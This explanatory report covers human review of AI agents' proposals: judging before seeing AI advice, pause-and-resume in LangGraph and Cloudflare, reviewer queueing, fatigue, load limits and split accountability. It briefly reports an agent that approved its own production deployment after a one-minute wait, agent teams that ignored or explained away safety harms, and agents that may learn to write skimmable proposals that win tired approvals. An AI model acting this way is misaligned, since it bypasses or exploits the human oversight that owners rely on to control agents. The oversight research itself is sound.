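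Judging first can also cause people to reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-ray images. One group saw the AI's output from the start. The other recorded a diagnosis, then saw the output and could revise. The second group changed only 5% of the diagnoses that disagreed with the AI, even though the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. The table shows their accuracy on the findings that radiologists were most likely to agree on.

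| | Saw the AI's output from the start | Judged first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first raised accuracy by four percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. If all errors are equally harmful, judging first helps overall only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. If accepting a wrong proposal is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, it helps once the AI is wrong about 5% of the time. The study was small and these differences could be chance, so the break-even points are only illustrations. But they suggest that judging first makes more sense for a structural choice that takes weeks to undo than for a queue that can be removed with one command.

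The extra time supports the same conclusion. If judging first adds five minutes to each question, a lead engineer who answers ten architecture questions a week would spend an extra 50 minutes a week. An infrastructure engineer who approves 50 small changes a day would spend more than four extra hours a day. Judging first could take much longer if the agent has read thousands of lines of code and the reviewer has to do the same to form an opinion.

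A reasonable compromise is to hide the agent's recommendation at first for architecture questions and anything irreversible, and show it immediately for the rest. In the hidden cases, the reviewer reads the options and evidence, picks one option, and writes a sentence explaining why. The software then shows her the recommendation and lets her change her answer. If she rarely changes it, even when the agent later turns out to have been right, the company is paying for advice she doesn't use.

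### Building the review path

Jarmak also sets out how to build the whole path from a proposal to a decision. In outline, her steps are:

1. Choose one workflow with serious consequences. Find the decision that lets the agent's work affect something outside it, such as a deployment, and name the person who owns that decision.
2. List the claims the reviewer has to establish. Attach something that could disprove each one, such as a test or a rehearsal, and mark the claims that need expert judgement.
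3. Measure the current path before adding any friction. Record how long the evidence takes to obtain, which tools and permissions it requires, where reviewers stop checking, and how often they approve without opening the evidence.
4. Ask for an independent judgement where a shallow check is both likely and dangerous. Keep an emergency bypass that records who used it, why, for what, on what evidence, and what has to happen afterwards.
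5. Build the monitoring from exact rules outward, using models only where rules aren't enough. Test it on cases that experts have labelled, and work out how many cases it will send to people.
6. Define what each question must contain, what it pauses and what restarts the work, then put a real rejection through the system.
7. After launch, check a sample of the cases that the monitors let through as well as those they flagged. Give the people who handle rare failures time to practise.

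The third step takes little work because the software can log whether a reviewer opened the evidence before pressing "approve". Suppose that happened in only 14 of 40 approvals. In the other 26, the reviewers may have been careless, they may have already known the answer, or the load test may have required a login that most of them didn't have. Jarmak argues that companies should treat attention as a matter of the effort required, not of character, so the first response should be to make the evidence easier to reach. Opening a file also doesn't prove that anybody read it. It can help to replace the "Have you reviewed this?" tick box with a request to name the test that shows an outsider still can't read the database, because a colleague can check the answer.

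The real rejection in step 6 matters because a control can look sound and do nothing. Jarmak audited an approval queue she had built and found ways around it. Some scripts kept running when a required component was missing, so an action could go ahead without approval.

One engineer synthesized these steps from research that, she notes, mostly predates agents that work alone for long periods. The measurements in step 3 are worth having even if the forcing function in step 4 does not help.

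### Saving the work and resuming it

An agent may wait two days for the product manager to answer, and its computer may restart in the meantime. The software therefore has to save the agent's state, send the question, and resume the agent when the answer arrives. Two current frameworks do this in different ways.

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, represents an agent's work as a graph of steps called nodes. According to LangChain's documentation, a node pauses by calling a function named `interrupt`:

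1. The function takes the question as its input and stops the node by raising an exception, the signal that programs normally use for errors.
2. A component called a checkpointer saves the state of the graph, in a database if the wait has to survive a restart. An identifier for the thread of work records which state to load later.
3. The application receives the question and shows it to a person. The graph waits indefinitely.
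4. The application runs the graph again with the same identifier and the answer, and `interrupt` returns that answer to the node.

The node then restarts from its first line, not from the line where it paused. If the export agent creates a storage area and then asks about the queue in the same node, it will try to create the storage area again when the answer arrives. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the question or make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them changes nothing.

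When a node contains several questions, LangGraph matches the answers to them by position. If the node skips the first question on its second run, the answer to that question could go to the next one, so a "yes" about encryption might approve a budget. General error-handling code around `interrupt` can also catch the exception it raises and prevent the pause.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes `waitForApproval`, which can pause a task for months without keeping the agent running. The examples limit the wait to seven days, whereas LangGraph waits indefinitely. A separate example schedules a reminder after four hours and an escalation after 24, each of which first checks that the task is still waiting. The documentation also shows how to record who decided, when and why.

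For code that a model generates as it works, Cloudflare uses a method closer to LangGraph's. If a developer has marked a tool as needing approval, the code stops before calling it. After approval, the code runs again from the start, but the system reads the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating the calls.

Developers still have to handle timeouts correctly. Cloudflare's timeout example raises an error if no approval came back, but its basic example, which processes an expense claim, doesn't check for one. If a timed-out wait returns without an approval, as the timeout example implies, a program copied from the basic example would still process the claim.

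Neither framework works out who should get the question, so the application has to supply the name.

### What the agent can do while it waits

Stopping until the reviewer answers is the safest choice, but often the most wasteful. In *Human-Near-the-Loop*, Barr describes running more than 40 coding sessions at once and coming back to find agents stuck on trivial choices, such as which library to use for reading command-line options. He built a tool that lets an agent ask him a question with a deadline. If he doesn't answer in time, the agent uses its best judgement and records what it chose.

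That works well for the choice of library. But in Barr's own example, the agent asks whether to deploy a program to production, waits one minute, and records the answer "Yes" with a note that "staging passed and prod is idle". The agent has approved its own deployment, and the log entry can't undo the effects.

Instead of stopping, an agent can work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, proceed on an assumption that it states and can reverse, or pass the question to the next person on the escalation path. It can also combine these, for example by finishing the file format while the question goes to the head of engineering.

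Proceeding on an assumption makes sense if

*q* × *U* < *W*

where *q* is the chance that the assumption is wrong, *U* is the cost of undoing the work, and *W* is the cost of waiting. Suppose the agent assumes that free accounts won't get exports, with a 30% chance of being wrong. If correcting that would cost $100 and a two-day delay would cost $500, the expected loss from proceeding is $30 and the agent should go ahead. *U* grows as more work comes to depend on the assumption, so the agent should recalculate, or stop after a set amount of work.

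| | While waiting | If the deadline passes | Not without an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure | Stop the action itself. Continue in a test environment. | Pass it on, within minutes if production is failing | Create, change or delete anything in production |
| Product | Build on a stated assumption, with the feature switched off | Remind the product manager, then pass it on | Release the feature to customers |
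| Architecture | Work on parts that every option needs | Pass it to the next person who can decide | Create a service or a dependency that others may start to use |

Working from an assumption while waiting suits product questions best, because the feature can stay switched off until somebody decides. An architectural assumption gets harder to reverse with each file the agent adds, though a prototype is fine if the agent deletes it afterwards. For infrastructure questions, the agent can prepare the exact change in the test environment and apply it as soon as the approval arrives.

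#### Why silence can't be consent

A reviewer who doesn't answer may agree with the proposal, but they may also be asleep, on holiday or in a meeting, or the question may have gone to the wrong person. The agent can't tell which, so silence gives it no reason to think anyone has looked at the proposal. Reviewers are also most likely to be silent when they have too many questions to answer, which is when a rule that treats silence as consent would let the most actions through unchecked.

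If an action is reversible, the company can correct a mistake when the reviewer returns. But if the agent deletes customers' files because nobody replied by Friday, the service owner's "no" on Monday comes too late. The expected loss in the formula also has no sensible upper limit, because *U* is the value of something the company can't get back.

Waiting for a reviewer can cause harm. If the export queue is filling a production database's disk at three in the morning, an agent that does nothing until the on-call engineer wakes up may cause an outage. To prevent this, the service owner can authorise a specific, reversible action in advance, such as pausing the queue when the disk is 95% full. The agent then acts on the owner's decision and doesn't have to treat the engineer's silence as approval.

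### Answers that are out of date

An approval applies to the system as it was when the agent asked. If the infrastructure engineer approves export storage at $200 a month and the product manager opens exports to free accounts before the agent acts, the engineer's approval doesn't cover the new $2,000 bill.

Longer waits make this more likely. If changes relevant to a question happen at random about three times per working week, the chance of at least one is roughly 2% during a 15-minute wait, 70% over two working days, and 95% over five. Answers to product and architecture questions will therefore often be slightly out of date, though most changes won't affect the answer.

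After a long pause, LangChain advises re-reading prices, policies and other outside facts before making any change. To do this reliably, the agent needs a record of what the approval covered:

1. When it asks, the agent saves the exact action, the version of everything the action would affect, and the facts behind the request, such as cost and volume.
2. The approval applies only to that record, and expires after a set time.
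3. Before acting, the agent reads the current values and compares them with the saved ones.
4. If nothing relevant has changed, it acts. If something has, it asks again and shows the reviewer only the difference.

The system could still change between the third step and the fourth. Many databases and cloud services guard against this by accepting a change only if the current version matches the one specified in the request. The new access rules that the platform engineer approved would then fail safely if a colleague had edited the existing rules a second earlier.

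The reviewer can also change the request, for example by approving half the storage. When an outside system controls the approval, LangChain recommends submitting a changed request as a new job, so that approval of one action can't authorise another. The program that resumes the agent should also look up the decision in the approval system, because a restart alone isn't evidence of approval.

A late answer can also conflict with one the agent already has. Suppose the lead engineer doesn't reply by Thursday, the head of engineering chooses the reporting service on Friday, and on Monday the lead engineer replies in favour of a new service. The first valid answer should close the question, so that the agent doesn't simply follow the latest message, and anyone who opens the question later should see that answer before replying. If the lead engineer still disagrees, she can ask the head of engineering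 to reopen the decision, and the agent can report how much work now depends on it.

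## When reviewers receive more questions than they can answer

A lead engineer who misses Thursday's deadline for answering an agent's question may have too many other questions to answer. Reviewer capacity is the number of questions a reviewer can answer with care in a given period. When agents ask more than that, answers arrive later, and reviewers may check less before answering. Simple mathematics gives a fair estimate of the delay, but there is less evidence about the effect on the quality of the answers.

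### How quickly delay grows

Suppose the platform engineer receives five questions an hour on average and can answer six. If one arrived every 12 minutes and each took exactly ten minutes to answer, no question would wait. But questions arrive irregularly, and one may take a minute while the next takes half an hour. When three arrive together, a queue forms, and the engineer has little spare time to clear it.

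Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a short formula for this case. Let λ (lambda) be the average number of questions that arrive per hour and μ (mu) the average number the reviewer can answer per hour. The average time from question to answer is

*T* = 1 / (μ − λ)

With five questions an hour, *T* is 1 / (6 − 5) = 1 hour, of which ten minutes is answering and the rest is waiting. With 5.7 questions an hour, it is 1 / 0.3, or 3 hours 20 minutes. With 14% more questions, the average time to an answer more than triples. The average number of unanswered questions, λ × *T*, rises from 5 to 19. At six questions an hour or more, the queue keeps growing.

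By the same arithmetic, a small drop in the number of questions can shorten the wait considerably. If the company removed a few repeated questions and brought arrivals back from 5.7 to 5 an hour, reviewers would answer the remaining questions 2 hours 20 minutes sooner on average.

The formula assumes that questions arrive independently and at a steady average rate, that the reviewer takes them in order, and that no agent gives up. It also assumes that answering times follow an exponential distribution, in which short answers are common and very long ones are rare. If every answer took exactly ten minutes, the average time from question to answer at five arrivals an hour would be 35 minutes instead of an hour. Most other violations of the assumptions make the wait longer. For example, engineers also have meetings and their own code to write, and agents that start on a schedule may all ask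 their first questions at nine in the morning.

### What specialisation costs

Routing by domain splits the questions into separate queues. Suppose an infrastructure engineer, a product manager and an architect each receive five questions an hour and can answer six. A question takes an hour on average from arrival to answer, including time in the queue. Sometimes the architect has a long queue while the product manager has nothing to answer, but the product manager can't answer the architect's questions.

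If all three could answer any question, they could share one queue, and nobody would be free while a question waited. The Erlang C formula gives the chance *C* that a new question has to wait when *n* reviewers share a queue. With *a* = λ/μ, it is

*C* = *X* / (*S* + *X*), where *X* = (*a*ⁿ / *n*!) × *n* / (*n* − *a*) and *S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)!

The average time to an answer is then

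*T* = *C* / (*n*μ − λ) + 1/μ

Here *n* is 3, λ is 15 and μ is 6, so *a* is 2.5. Then *X* is 15.625, *S* is 6.625 and *C* is 15.625 / 22.25 = 0.70. The average wait is 0.70 / 3 of an hour, or 14 minutes, and answering takes another 10 minutes. A question that took an hour with three specialists takes about 24 minutes with three interchangeable reviewers.

Besides the earlier assumptions, the formula assumes that all three people answer every kind of question equally fast. This is doubtful, because an infrastructure engineer would have to look up facts about the free plan that the product manager knows by heart. If the generalists answered 5.36 questions an hour instead of 6, about 11% fewer, the average would return to an hour.

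| Questions per hour in each domain | Three specialists | Three generalists, equally fast | Three generalists, 11% fewer answers an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 5 | 1 hour | 24 minutes | 1 hour |
| 5.7 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | Queue keeps growing |

When few questions arrive, specialisation adds about five minutes per question, which is worth it for a better answer. It adds far more when reviewers are busy, but slower generalists also do worst then, and at 5.7 questions an hour they can't keep up. Generalists may also give worse answers or lack the authority to answer. Merging the three domains into one queue is therefore a poor way to save time.

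Sharing a queue within a domain is more promising. When two infrastructure engineers take ten questions an hour from one queue, questions get answers in 33 minutes on average. That achieves about three-quarters of the time saved by pooling all three domains. Meta found that reviews finish sooner when one named person is responsible. A shared queue can still provide this if the system waits until one of the two engineers is free and then assigns the question to that engineer by name.

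### How overload affects judgement

A long queue is easy to see, but a reviewer can shorten it by checking less. The delay figures then look normal even though the reviewer is still overloaded.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) brings together research on how automation affects the people who supervise it. One effect is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The platform engineer might see access rules that look sensible and not check who would lose access, even on the first question of the day.

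Approval fatigue sets in as people approve one prompt after another and gradually stop paying attention to what they are approving. Loss of skill probably takes longer. An engineer who used to design storage and now only approves agents' designs gets less practice, and may become worse at recognising a bad design. Mitchell and colleagues link this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

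These effects need different remedies. A break may help a tired reviewer but won't restore a lost skill. Adding a second reviewer halves the load, but both reviewers will be just as inclined to trust a plausible proposal.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains agents on people's approvals, a tired person's quick "yes" counts as a success. The agents may then learn to write confident proposals that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval more likely.

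Their paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from users' own accounts. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how much worse a reviewer's decisions become after 50 approvals.

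Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Over time, people relied more on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When a direct-answer system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article is about AI in government and doesn't give the size of the effect.

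In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar permission prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue or habit rather than trust in the agent, and a company that drops a check because reviewers always approve could be removing it for the wrong reason.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents' handling of files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever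 code that script contains. Because the study covers only reports of trouble, it can't show how often automatic approval ends badly, but it does suggest that reviewers need fewer and more informative prompts.

### Simulations of a tiring reviewer

The threshold rule for choosing which results to review treated the reviewers' success rate as fixed. Turan lets it fall as requests accumulate. The simulation reuses the 125 coding-agent actions on which the three AI reviewers agreed only moderately (κ = 0.52), and one reviewer sees those that the program doesn't allow. Up to a capacity of *C* reviews, the reviewer stops every dangerous action. After that, the reviewer's reliability drops by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%:

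reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond *C*)

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 60% reliable at the 45th review and 20% reliable from the 65th on. Turan then varied the escalation rate, the share of the agent's actions that go to the reviewer.

| Reviewer capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
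| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating more actions to a human reviewer makes the simulated system safer up to a point, then less safe. At low escalation rates, the program lets dangerous actions through without review, while at high rates the reviewer gets tired and approves them.

Companies should not copy the 64%, because it depends heavily on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not fit to measurements of people. Over 125 reviews with a capacity of 25, the curve alone gives an average reliability of just under 50%, so about half the dangerous actions would pass if they were spread evenly. A gentler curve, or a lunch break halfway through, would let fewer pass and could change the safest rate. The simulation also counts 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, far more than a normal day's work would include.

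Comparing the rows is more useful. At a capacity of 25, 57% of dangerous actions pass when everything goes to the reviewer. Choosing the best escalation rate cuts that to 42%, while doubling the capacity and still sending everything cuts it to 39%. In this model, a second fresh reviewer would help about as much as a perfectly chosen threshold.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that decides whether an AI model or a person should classify each image in a long series. To account for fatigue, it considers both the image and how many the person has already classified that session. Because it learns from whole sessions, it can give easy images to the model and save the person's attention for hard ones that come later.

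These tests also simulate the person with a formula. The simulated person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines. On one set of images, it starts between 70% and 90%, peaks between 80% and 100%, and can fall to between 40% and 50%. FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods on four sets of images, whatever share of the work the person did. This shows that a program can exploit a fatigue curve of this kind, but not that engineers have one. The simulated person also doesn't recover until the next session.

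Zhang and colleagues cite one real example, a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 would have been typical. One example isn't enough to establish a curve of how workload affects reviewers' accuracy. Turan proposes fitting the curve to real reviewers and knows of no earlier measurement for people who review agents' actions. Until someone measures it, a company can't look up how many questions an engineer can answer before getting careless.

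### What happened when the load doubled

The most detailed field evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 196,212 pull requests and a panel of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study concerns review of finished code, not questions agents ask mid-task, but the same specialists would probably have to handle both.

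The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
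| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This would be expected if reviewers have a fixed amount of careful attention and approve the rest with little scrutiny. It doesn't prove carelessness, because a reviewer can read a good change closely and have nothing to add, or find that an automated reviewer has already raised the point.

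The available measures don't show more faulty code reaching the main codebase, as would be expected if overload had ruined the reviews. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers treat as essentially flat. It would probably have risen if the company had started approving everything. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

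Perhaps much of the earlier human review had caught little that mattered, or the automated reviewers caught the same things. There may also be damage that these measures miss. Engineers reverse a change only when somebody notices the fault, and He et al. warn that their figures don't capture defects, incidents or code that becomes hard to maintain. They read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but a slow decline remains possible.

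After the target was announced, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The labelled pull requests may tend to involve more complicated work, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the delay.

Data from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people wrote fewer review comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. Reviewers may have been paying less attention to everything, or the newer code may have needed fewer comments per line. AI-assisted pull requests were less likely to get a human review, typically by about eight percentage points, but weighting by contributor removed the gap, so a few very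 prolific contributors may account for it.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with an AI tool had no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than human ones, although all five agents' work was merged faster on average. Some of those comments may just be instructions telling the agent to try again, so more comments don't necessarily mean more careful review. There is better evidence that human review becomes less thorough than that the software gets worse.

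### The price of human attention

Reviewers' time can cost more than the agents do. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable cost of running a bank's customer service agent, while use of the AI model makes up 20–25%. For an agent that signs up new bank customers, McKinsey expects risk and business specialists to review 10–20% of runs.

On these figures, halving the amount of review would cut variable costs by 35–38%, while halving the price of the model would cut them by 10–13%, so McKinsey advises companies to redesign the work so that fewer cases need a person. The estimate comes from McKinsey's own analysis of one kind of agent. McKinsey notes that generating code uses the model much more, so oversight is probably a smaller share of a coding agent's costs. The potential savings also give a company a strong reason to cut review,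 whether or not that is safe. Someone should therefore check what the reviewers were catching before the company cuts the review budget.

### Load limits

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by level of risk and period of time. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. They suggest tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each request, and how often reviewers overrule the agent.

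They give no figure for the limit, but the queueing formula can supply part of one. To keep the average time to an answer at or below *T*, arrivals must stay at or below

λ = μ − 1/*T*

If a reviewer can answer six questions an hour, a target of one hour allows her to receive five questions an hour, and a target of 30 minutes allows four. With the 30-minute target, she has no questions to answer for a third of her time. If a manager treats that time as spare capacity and fills it with more questions, the queue grows. She can instead use it for work that she can put down when a question arrives.

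The second part of the limit is the point at which her answers get worse, which the company has to measure for itself. The company should use whichever of the two parts is lower. The limit should hold even when a sudden rush of requests seems urgent, because someone who wants a harmful action approved may benefit if the reviewer is overloaded.

### Pausing agents

Pausing agents often reduces output only slightly when the reviewer is already overloaded. Suppose one reviewer can answer six questions an hour, and each agent works for an hour on average before it has a question, then stops until it gets an answer.

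| Agents running | Agents working at any moment, on average | Average time to an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.2 | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 5.3 | 31 minutes |
| 12 | 5.9 | 1 hour 1 minute |
| 20 | 6.0 | 2 hours 20 minutes |

Going from eight agents to 20 adds less than one agent's worth of work, because the reviewer can restart only six agents an hour while the other 14 wait. The queue doesn't grow forever in this case, because a waiting agent doesn't ask more questions. An agent that works on other parts of its task while it waits will get more done than the table shows, but it may also ask more questions.

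A company with 20 agents and one reviewer would therefore lose very little by pausing 12 of them, and the reviewer would feel far less pressure to hurry. The company should pause the agents whose work matters least, but not one partway through a production change that would be unsafe to leave half finished.

### Sorting by risk

Sorting questions by seriousness lets the reviewer answer the serious ones first and lets the company stop sending some of the others. Suppose five questions arrive an hour, one of them serious, and the reviewer can answer six an hour. If she finishes her current question and then takes any serious one next, serious questions are answered in 20 minutes on average and the rest in 1 hour 10 minutes. The overall average is still an hour, because the order doesn't change the amount of work.

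If an automatic rule could safely settle two of the four minor questions, only three questions an hour would arrive, and the average would fall to 20 minutes even without prioritizing any of them. Reid and colleagues would let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions.

Sorting is dangerous because a program may wrongly mark a change to database access as minor, and the only person who might have stopped the change then never sees it. The sample checks that Jarmak recommends would reveal some of these mistakes, but they would use up part of the time that sorting saves.

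According to O'Reilly, Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code at Anthropic, said that the company's engineers produce roughly 200% more code than a year ago and that review has become the main constraint. To reduce the load on reviewers, her team made the author of each pull request responsible for it from start to finish, including any bugs after release. Otherwise, she said, junior engineers submit many pull requests and senior engineers end up "drowning" in code that may not have been tested properly.

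The same idea could apply to agents' questions. The product manager could check that her agent's question about the queue is complete before it goes to the platform engineer. That would save him time on badly prepared questions, though it would move some of the work to her and wouldn't replace his judgement.

### Breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, shifts for long or high-stakes reviews, and moving people between tasks. In a company that routes questions by domain, reviewers have to rotate within their domain. An infrastructure engineer can't rest by answering product questions, but two infrastructure engineers can split the day so that each gets half of it free from agents' questions. A team with only one architect can't split the day this way, and may have to limit the questions or let them wait.

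To avoid losing their skills, reviewers need to keep doing the work they judge. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a proportion of decisions for people to make themselves. The platform engineer might design one storage change a week without an agent, which would take a few hours and remind him what the agents' designs have to take into account. The evidence for these measures comes mainly from research into other kinds of work, and nobody appears to have tested them on people who review coding agents.

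### Planted errors

A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by sending them proposals it knows are wrong, such as one to give every employee access to the customer database. The system records whether the reviewer rejects the proposal, and it blocks the action either way.

Reid and colleagues would also use real past cases. People first work out the right answer with plenty of time, and the company then checks how often reviewers reach that answer under their usual load. The difference indicates how much reviewers miss because of the load.

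Measuring a reviewer's catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. Suppose the platform engineer reviews 50 small changes a day, one of which contains a planted error. After 20 working days he has caught 14 of 20, or 70%, but his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Combining results across the team would give a more precise figure sooner. With enough planted errors, the company could also compare catch rates early and late in the day, and so measure the fatigue curve that Turan had to assume.

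The method suits infrastructure approvals much better than architecture questions. If an architect answers ten questions a week and one is planted, she spends a tenth of her reviewing time on it, and people may not agree on which answer was wrong. Having a colleague review a few of her past decisions would probably be more informative.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge employees' performance. Reviewers may also change how they work to improve their scores. A reviewer who refuses everything will catch every planted error, so the company also has to count the sound proposals that were refused. Reviewers should know in advance that some proposals are planted and what happens when they miss one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining for those who do. If several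 reviewers start missing planted errors at the same time of day, the load limit is probably too high.

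## Who is accountable when many people review

Suppose three people answer the export agent's questions in one week. On Monday the infrastructure engineer approves storage for 20,000 files a month, each kept for 30 days, at $200 a month. On Tuesday the lead engineer decides that exports will run inside the reporting service. On Wednesday the product manager opens exports to free accounts. All three have the authority to decide, and each gives a sensible answer to the question the agent asked.

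Free accounts multiply the number of stored files by ten, to 200,000, and raise the bill to $2,000. Using the reporting service instead of a separate export service also raises the number of employees who can open each file from three to 60, a factor of 20. Together, these changes create 200 times as many ways for an employee to see a customer's data. Nobody approved that increase, because each reviewer saw only part of it.

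### Four kinds of responsibility

People often call a reviewer "responsible" without saying what for. Handling an agent's question involves at least four roles, and one person may hold several.

| Role | In the export task | What the person answers for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers a question | A storage specialist tells the agent what a gigabyte costs | Whether the fact is right |
| Approves an action | The infrastructure engineer lets the agent create the storage area | Checking the action as the request described it |
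| Owns a decision | The product manager settles who gets exports | The result, including advice she took or ignored |
| Owns the agent | An engineering manager sets the agent's permissions and routing rules | What the agent may do without asking, where its questions go, and stopping it |

Each of the three reviewers can defend their own decision. The agent's owner has a weaker defense, because the routing rules split the task and put nobody in charge of the whole. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware says the executive who approves an agent's role should be responsible for that design, and an employee who reviews one exception should be responsible only for the decision they can really make. Daria Hvizdalova of Make, another software company, says no agent's workflow should run without a named owner, and ITPro adds that this owner must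 be able to change or suspend it. These are opinions, mostly from people whose companies sell software, but they fit the example well.

### When each reviewer assumes that another will act

Any of the three reviewers could have asked who would be able to open the files, but each could assume that another already had. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have found evidence for it in experiments.

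In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had each student talk over an intercom from a separate room. The other voices were recordings, and one of the recorded speakers appeared to have a seizure. They varied how many other people each student believed were listening.

| Other listeners, besides the victim | Students who reported the seizure before it ended | Time to report |
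| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

A victim with five listeners has five chances of help, which might make up for each person's hesitation. If each of *n* listeners helps with probability *P*, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ

If five listeners each independently have a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 84%, about the same as the 85% for a lone listener. The help would also come later. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had helped, but none of the students who believed four others were listening had. The students who never reported the seizure weren't indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right.

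The experiment resembles split review in that the students couldn't see what the others were doing, but it is otherwise quite different. Only 13 students were tested at each of the largest and smallest group sizes, the emergency lasted about two minutes, and nobody had to judge a technical proposal. Meta's trial of assigning one named person is closer to software work, though it measured how quickly people reviewed, not how carefully.

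*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with AI agents that is even closer to the export problem. The agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a managing agent split it into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent.

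With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and one to five points for two less capable models. Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap, whether each coding agent had its own reviewer, the coding agents reviewed each other, or the managing agent reviewed everything. Instructions to consider the safety of the whole system didn't fix these reviews, and neither did telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety.

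The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system, with permission to change any file, and to have the managing agent write a document setting out the system's safety requirements for everyone. Without these measures, agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program. When they did find harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job.

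The agents all ran on one company's models, so the result may not apply to people. "Safer" here also means choosing to miss fewer cases over having a program that costs less to run. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that a company can fix the export problem by adding "please consider the whole system" to each reviewer's request.

### Many hands

If the export files leak, the company will want to know who was at fault. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argued that it is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for a government's decisions because so many officials contribute to them in so many ways. He called this "the problem of many hands." He rejected the two usual solutions, relying on rank and holding the group collectively responsible, and argued for judging each person by what they caused and what they could have chosen.

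*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) gives a later version of this argument, in which a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Negligent ignorance is no excuse. Nor can a reviewer plead that somebody else would have approved the request anyway, because that excuse would clear every reviewer. The argument is philosophical and doesn't rest on experiments, but it gives an investigator questions to ask.

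All three approvals contributed to the exposure of the export files. The infrastructure engineer has a fairly good excuse if the request he reviewed mentioned 20,000 files and gave no sign that there could be more. The lead engineer's excuse is weaker if the agent told her that free accounts could raise the volume tenfold. The product manager knew that the files held personal data and could have asked who would be able to open them. None of these faults seems proportionate to a leak of 200,000 files, and Thompson accepts that the harm an organisation does can exceed the combined faults of its members.

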